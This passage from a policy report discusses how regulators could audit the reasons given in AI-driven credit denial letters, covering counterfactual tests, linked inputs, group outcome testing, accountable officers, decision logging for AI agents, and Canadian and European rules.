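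The audit requires little computation. If the auditor tries 50 replacement values for each stated reason, it takes 15,300 runs of the model, about as many as the Shapley calculation in the earlier credit simulation takes to explain five applicants. Most of the effort goes into getting access to the right version of the model and finding staff who can use it.

The test shows whether the stated reason mattered, but not whether the lender left out one that mattered more. To find that out, the auditor has to change the unlisted factors too. Rerunning the model doesn't help if a loan officer refused the applicant after the model approved the loan. A random sample will include few people from small groups, so an auditor checking a particular group should draw extra notices sent to its members.

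### Why a reversed decision is the wrong test

An audit can reject true reasons and accept trivial ones if it tests whether changing the stated reason turns the refusal into an approval, although that test would be simpler. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated default risk is above 20%.

| Stated main reason | Risk before | Risk after changing it | Shift | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
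| Recent bankruptcy | 60% | 30% | 30 points | Refuse |
| Short time at current address | 20.5% | 19.5% | 1 point | Approve |

A test based on reversals would count the first letter as false, even though the bankruptcy accounts for half of that applicant's risk. It would pass the second letter, although nearly all of that applicant's risk comes from something else. Lenders could then do well on the audit by citing trivial factors to people who narrowly missed approval, while accurate letters to people with several serious problems would fail.

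When an American lender lists a factor in a denial notice, it claims that the factor was a main reason for the denial, not that fixing it would have led to approval. The audit should therefore measure how much the score shifts when that factor changes. If the lender's letter promises approval with lower balances, the auditor should also check whether lowering them changes the decision.

The auditor also has to define "barely moves". One way is to divide the shift by the whole gap between the applicant and the baseline:

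$$s_r=\frac{f(x)-f(x_{r\to b})}{f(x)-f(b)}$$

Here *f* is the model's score, *x* is the applicant's file, *b* is the baseline file, and $x_{r\to b}$ is the applicant's file with the stated reason *r* set to its baseline value. In the earlier loan example, a longer history removes 30 of the 35 points, or 86%, between the applicant and someone with neither problem. Lower balances remove 71%. The figures add up to more than 100% because each change also removes the extra risk from having both problems. An auditor might fail any main reason that scores under 10%, as long as the auditor sets that threshold before seeing the results.

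### How linked inputs can spoil the test

Some of the 24 failures may come from a flaw in the test. Suppose a file contains the same missed payment twice, once from a credit bureau and once from the lender's own records, and the model raises the risk score if either entry is present. A letter that cites the missed payment is accurate. But if the auditor deletes only one entry, the score stays the same and the letter appears false.

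The auditor should therefore change together all entries that describe the same fact. If 15 of the 24 failures then disappear, the remaining nine are 3% of the sample, with an interval of about 1.6% to 5.6%. The original 24 failures clearly put the lender over the 5% limit, but the new interval includes 5%, so the result is now inconclusive.

Linked inputs can also make a false reason look true. If the auditor changes an applicant's card balances but not their utilisation, the model gets an impossible file, and its score may jump only because the two figures no longer match.

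Changing linked inputs together helps with both problems, but someone has to decide which inputs belong together. A lender that grouped every input under "credit record" would pass every time, because changing everything always moves the score. The auditor or regulator should set the groups, and the letters should give reasons no broader than those groups.

Sometimes two separate problems are each enough for a refusal. If a model assigns a 60% risk to anyone with either a bankruptcy or a foreclosure, removing one of them from the file of someone with both leaves the risk at 60%. To account for this, the auditor can change all the reasons in the letter together before deciding that the letter is false.

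### Whether the reasons have to be stable

A regulator could also require that the reasons stay the same when the lender retrains its model or uses another explainer. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) proposes a score for each explanation. Half the score depends on how much of the prediction the top factors cover, 30% on whether SHAP and LIME rank the factors alike, and 20% on whether similar decisions get similar explanations over time. A decision counts as unexplained if no explainer produces an explanation that reaches a chosen score.

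Pathak applied this to a fraud detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day. On the day of an audit, 23% of all its decisions were below the threshold, compared with 62% in the category with the highest regulatory risk. An average can therefore obscure problems in the riskiest decisions, which is a good reason to sample those more heavily. But this is a single case study, and its figures are hard to reconcile. Pathak says the share rose by 0.8 percentage points a week, which would add about 42 points over the year of the study.

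None of the three parts of the score involves changing the stated reason and rerunning the model, so two explainers that make the same mistake would score well. A true explanation could also score badly, because SHAP and LIME measure different things. Caraker and colleagues' theorem also means that a lender may have to choose between reasons that are stable and reasons that are true of the model it used. Instability is therefore more useful for choosing which letters to test than for failing a lender. Measuring it also takes extra work, since the lender has to run a second explainer and train extra versions of its model.

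### The auditor's own explainer and access to the model

An auditor could run a separate explainer, with settings the lender doesn't control, and compare its results with the lender's letters. Wachter and colleagues proposed interfaces through which a trusted third party could do something similar with counterfactuals. But if the two explainers gave different results, the auditor would still have to change the inputs and rerun the model to find out which was right. So the auditor's own explainer adds fairly little once the auditor can run the model.

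Access to the model and data matters more than any other requirement except the record, because nearly every test depends on it. Access catches few problems unless someone uses it, so regulators must pay for skilled staff. Companies also worry about their secrets. The AI Act gives market surveillance authorities access to documentation and training data. According to Mahale, they can see source code only after these materials have proved insufficient. For the 300-notice test, examiners need to run the model on altered files but don't need its code. A secure connection to the right version would be enough if they could be sure that version behaved normally.

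### Testing outcomes by group

A lender can send truthful letters and still discriminate. Better Markets describes the case of Earnest Operations, a student lender that settled with the Massachusetts attorney general for $2.5 million in 2025. Its model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which penalised graduates of historically Black colleges, including some with strong credit scores. A letter naming the college's default rate would have passed the 300-notice test, but comparing results for different groups exposed the problem.

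Better Markets also cites Upstart, an online lender whose independent monitor found that its model approved Black applicants less often. Upstart declined to switch to an available model that discriminated less. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending.

Better Markets wants lenders to run such tests before and after they deploy a model, look for less discriminatory models, and adopt any that are materially better. The tests require data on each applicant's group, or at least an estimate of it. They don't show whether any letter is true, since a lender could approve every group at the same rate and still give false reasons in every letter. An audit therefore needs both kinds of test. In the United States, group tests also face a legal obstacle because Regulation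 B no longer has an effects test to give the results force.

### A person who answers for the reasons

Better Markets would also require each institution to name a person accountable for the system. This costs very little, and it would help when a lender buys its credit model from one company and its explainer from another, because neither supplier could leave an applicant's complaint for the other to handle.

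Responsibility alone doesn't make letters accurate. A manager responsible for 20,000 letters a year can't check them all, and may sign whatever the software produces. The requirement would work better if the manager had to sign the results of the 300-notice test, including the failure rate, and say what the lender had done about the failures.

Better Markets complains that the OCC's new framework for examiners ignores the responsibility of boards and senior managers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS. That seems slightly unfair, since Morrison Foerster notes that the framework describes boards and senior managers naming accountable executives, though only as something a bank "may" do.

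### What an agent would have to log

An auditor can't check an AI agent's decision just by changing one input and rerunning a formula, because the agent may have taken dozens of steps, some of them partly random. Mahale's specification contains twelve requirements that would let someone work out later which step caused the outcome. The requirements build on each other in levels.

| Level | What the company records | What an investigator can do |
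|---|---|---|
| 0 | General documentation, plus whatever events the company chooses to log | Monitor the system as a whole |
| 1 | The order and type of each step, its inputs and outputs, and the rule that turns the result into a decision | Reconstruct what happened |
| 2 | The source of every random choice, the probabilities behind it, the software and hardware, which tools are safe to rerun, and outside data as it stood at the time | Change one step and replay the rest |
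| 3 | All of this for as long as the documentation, under one identifier shared by every company involved, with the direction of each effect and the number of cases where a measure failed | Defend the answer if someone disputes it |

Mahale says most monitoring tools already reach level 1. Level 2 is the important one because an investigator can find out what caused a decision only at that level.

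Suppose a lending agent fetches a credit report, looks up the lender's policy, calls an affordability calculator and recommends refusal. To learn whether the report caused the refusal, an investigator substitutes a different report and replays the later steps. Fetching a real report again might add another inquiry to the applicant's credit file, so the record has to mark that tool as unsafe to rerun. The policy may also have changed since, so the record must include the version the agent read.

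Random choices are harder to handle, because a replay that makes new ones can attribute the outcome to the wrong step. Mahale solves this by calculating each random number only from the decision's identity, the step number and the replay number. The affordability step then gets the same random number in the replay, even if an earlier step produced a longer text. This takes no extra work if the company does it when designing the agent, but nobody can add it to past decisions.

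Using the same random number doesn't remove all the noise, because the new report also changes the probabilities of the words the model could choose for its recommendation.

| Word | Probability with the original report | Probability with the new report | Random numbers that give the same word both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 50% | 40% | 0 to 0.4 |
| Refer | 30% | 30% | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Approve | 20% | 30% | 0.8 to 1 |

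The runs agree 80% of the time. "Refer" is equally likely in both, but its range has moved from 0.5–0.8 to 0.4–0.7, so some numbers that used to give "refer" now give "approve". If the company also kept the original probabilities, the investigator could use a method that matches the runs as often as possible. That is

$$\sum_i \min(p_i,q_i)$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of word *i* in the two runs. Here it comes to 40% + 30% + 20%, or 90%.

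The difference can be far larger when a model chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000. In one of Mahale's simulations with a vocabulary that size, the better method kept the runs in agreement 82% of the time, compared with 0.4% for shared random numbers alone. Storing the probabilities is the most expensive requirement, and Mahale expects companies to bargain over it by arguing that the results would be less precise without them but still usable. If runs agreed only 0.4% of the time, an investigator might learn almost nothing from a replay. But the simulations used artificial probabilities, and Mahale has not run the method on a real language model.

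The audit should also require the final decision to come from a fixed rule that doesn't call a model, such as one that reads "refuse" from a labelled field. Using a second language model to judge whether a paragraph amounts to a refusal would mix that model's randomness with the effect under study.

Level 3 deals with ways a result can mislead. In one artificial example, a retrieval raises the outcome by 0.40 through later steps but lowers it by 0.10 directly, for a total effect of 0.30. Dividing 0.40 by 0.30 gives 133%, which makes no sense as the share of the effect that came through later steps. Mahale would have companies report the separate effects with their signs, and state how often they left out a share because it was meaningless.

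An auditor could check whether a company had met the specification by looking at the records, without access to the agent. But no company has tried the specification, and Mahale's views on cost are based on reasoning rather than measurement. A lender that rents its language model usually can't control the supplier's random numbers or hardware, so the supplier would have to cooperate. The records would make an answer possible, but the investigator could still choose the wrong measure.

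### What campaigners, Canada and standards bodies ask for

In its August submission, Better Markets explains how the guaranteed explanations it called for in November would work. Before using a system, a lender would have to show that it could produce specific, accurate and individual reasons, and could not use its model's complexity as an excuse. Applicants would learn that AI was materially involved and have a workable way to contest errors. As evidence of need, the group cites a winter 2025 supervisory report in which the CFPB found that AI credit-scoring models were issuing denials that the institutions could not explain as the law requires.

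The proposal puts the burden of proof in the right place but doesn't define what would prove that a reason is accurate. Without that standard, a lender could attach an explainer's output to every letter and say it had complied. The 300-notice test, or a similar one, would set that standard.

Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), approaches the problem through model management. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027, defines a model broadly enough to include any statistical or AI method that turns input data into results. Unlike the American guidance of April 2026, the definition does not exclude generative AI. An explainer would therefore seem to count as a model, as would a language model that writes refusal letters. The bank would have to identify each one, rate its risk and, unless the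 risk was negligible, list it in an inventory and have someone review it. The guideline also distinguishes the people who own, develop, review and approve a model, and covers models bought from outside suppliers.

That would close a gap in the American rules, but E-23 protects applicants only indirectly. It defines model risk as harm to the institution, and banks may exempt models whose risk is negligible. A bank might exempt its letter-writing software on that basis, although it may consider the effect on customers when assessing risk. The American OCC framework has a similar weakness, because it suggests judging systems by the consequences of failure and gives a model limited to internal drafting as an example of low risk. A bank may see a refusal letter as mere drafting, even though it goes to an applicant who will act on it.

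E-23 is flexible about explanations. Someone proposing an AI model should consider how much explainability it needs and whether a "black box" calls for other controls. OSFI added more guidance on explainability after institutions asked for it, but its *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline doesn't prohibit any type of model. A bank could therefore keep an opaque model and rely partly on controls such as closer monitoring. Those controls might protect the bank without making its letters true.

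The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC issued a draft standard on logging in May as part of their *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Mahale found that the European Commission's request for this standard specifies its content in 32 words, which only refer back to the logging article of the AI Act. That article gives little detail about what logs must contain, so the drafters have had to supply it themselves. Mahale describes the draft as unavailable to the public, but the German standards body DIN sells a 24-page English version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), to anyone for €90.50.

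Companion drafts cover transparency and human oversight. A separate draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, is meant to make AI logs useful to auditors and others, and is planned for publication in June 2027. These standards could settle what companies record, but regulators would still have to decide how to test a stated reason and how many failures to accept.

### Three ways to write the rule

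People who favor separate explainers, readable models or performance testing would write quite different rules, and each set of rules would need different versions for credit, medicine and AI agents.

| | Separate explainer | Readable model | Performance testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Any model, with an explainer that passes regular tests on the lender's own refusals | A readable model, unless a serious search finds none that predicts about as well | Any model that predicts well for the lender's applicants, including some it would have refused. The reasons the law requires must pass a test too |
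| Medical device | A tested explanation with each output, if the clinician has time to use it | A readable model for data such as blood tests, and an opaque one for images only if nothing readable works as well | Trials before use and monitoring afterwards, with results for each patient group. Explanations are optional |
| AI agent | Enough records to change a step and replay the rest | The agent may collect facts, but a readable model decides | Repeated tests of the agent's decisions, with a duty to suspend it if results get worse |

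The rule for separate explainers would be stricter in medicine than it looks, because many heat maps have failed basic tests. Makers of imaging devices might have to remove them until they had better explanations. For agents, the readable-model rule makes the decision easy to check, but the facts the agent collects could still be wrong, so the auditor has to compare them with the original documents.

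Performance testing is hardest to apply to a lending agent. Testers face the usual lack of repayment records for refused applicants. The agent may also decide the same file differently on different days, so testers have to run each case several times.

All three camps could accept requirements for a record of each decision, examiner access to the model and data, results broken down by group, and a person who answers for the system. A regulator needs these whether it is checking a readable model, a performance claim, or an explainer. In credit, disclosing the baseline should also be uncontroversial, since even a scorecard needs one to rank its reasons.

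They could probably also agree on a rule that anyone who gives a reason must be able to show that it is true. Supporters of performance testing don't want to require explanations from medical devices, but they object to misleading explanations. A lender with a readable model would pass easily, as long as whatever writes the letter copies the model's reasons correctly. The requirement that reasons be stable and the auditor's separate explainer would appeal mainly to people who already want explainers.

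### What would settle the remaining disputes

Supporters of complex models say accuracy benefits borrowers as well as lenders. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) says machine learning can reduce both mistaken denials and loans to people who can't repay. To find out how much of that benefit readable models would lose, a supervisor could give data from 20 lenders to two teams with equal budgets. One team would build the best readable model it could, and the other could use any model, including the newest pretrained ones. The supervisor would set an acceptable accuracy gap beforehand and test both teams' models on later applicants. If the readable models stayed within that gap at nearly all the lenders, Rudin's rule would sacrifice little accuracy.

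Supervisory data could show whether lenders can rely on explainers. A regulator could run the 300-notice test at many lenders and publish the failure rates by type of model and explainer. If lenders that had tested their explainers in advance rarely failed, there would be much less reason to ban opaque models to keep letters accurate. If 8% of their letters still failed after the auditor had accounted for linked inputs, the case for readable models would be strong. Outside auditors could also retest letters that lenders had already tested, which would show how much the tester's independence matters.

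Nobody knows how much difference a better letter makes to refused applicants. Lenders could send the usual reasons to everyone and add a tested counterfactual for a random half, then follow both groups for two years to see how many people corrected an error in their file and how many later got a loan they repaid.

In medicine, comparing doctors who see faithful explanations with doctors who see false ones needs a third group who see only the prediction. If faithful explanations didn't help doctors reject more incorrect predictions than this third group did, regulators would have little reason to demand an explanation with every output.

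Mahale planned, but couldn't run, an experiment on agents that would rank the steps of real decisions by what ordinary monitoring tools record, such as how long each step took, how much text it produced and whether it was the final action. The experiment would compare those rankings with the effects of changing each step and replaying the rest. Mahale predicts a poor match, with the tools ranking steps too high if they came late or produced a lot of text. If ordinary logs were enough to identify the right steps, companies could skip the expensive records at level 2. The experiment needs a live system, which a bank supervisor is better placed to obtain than an independent researcher.
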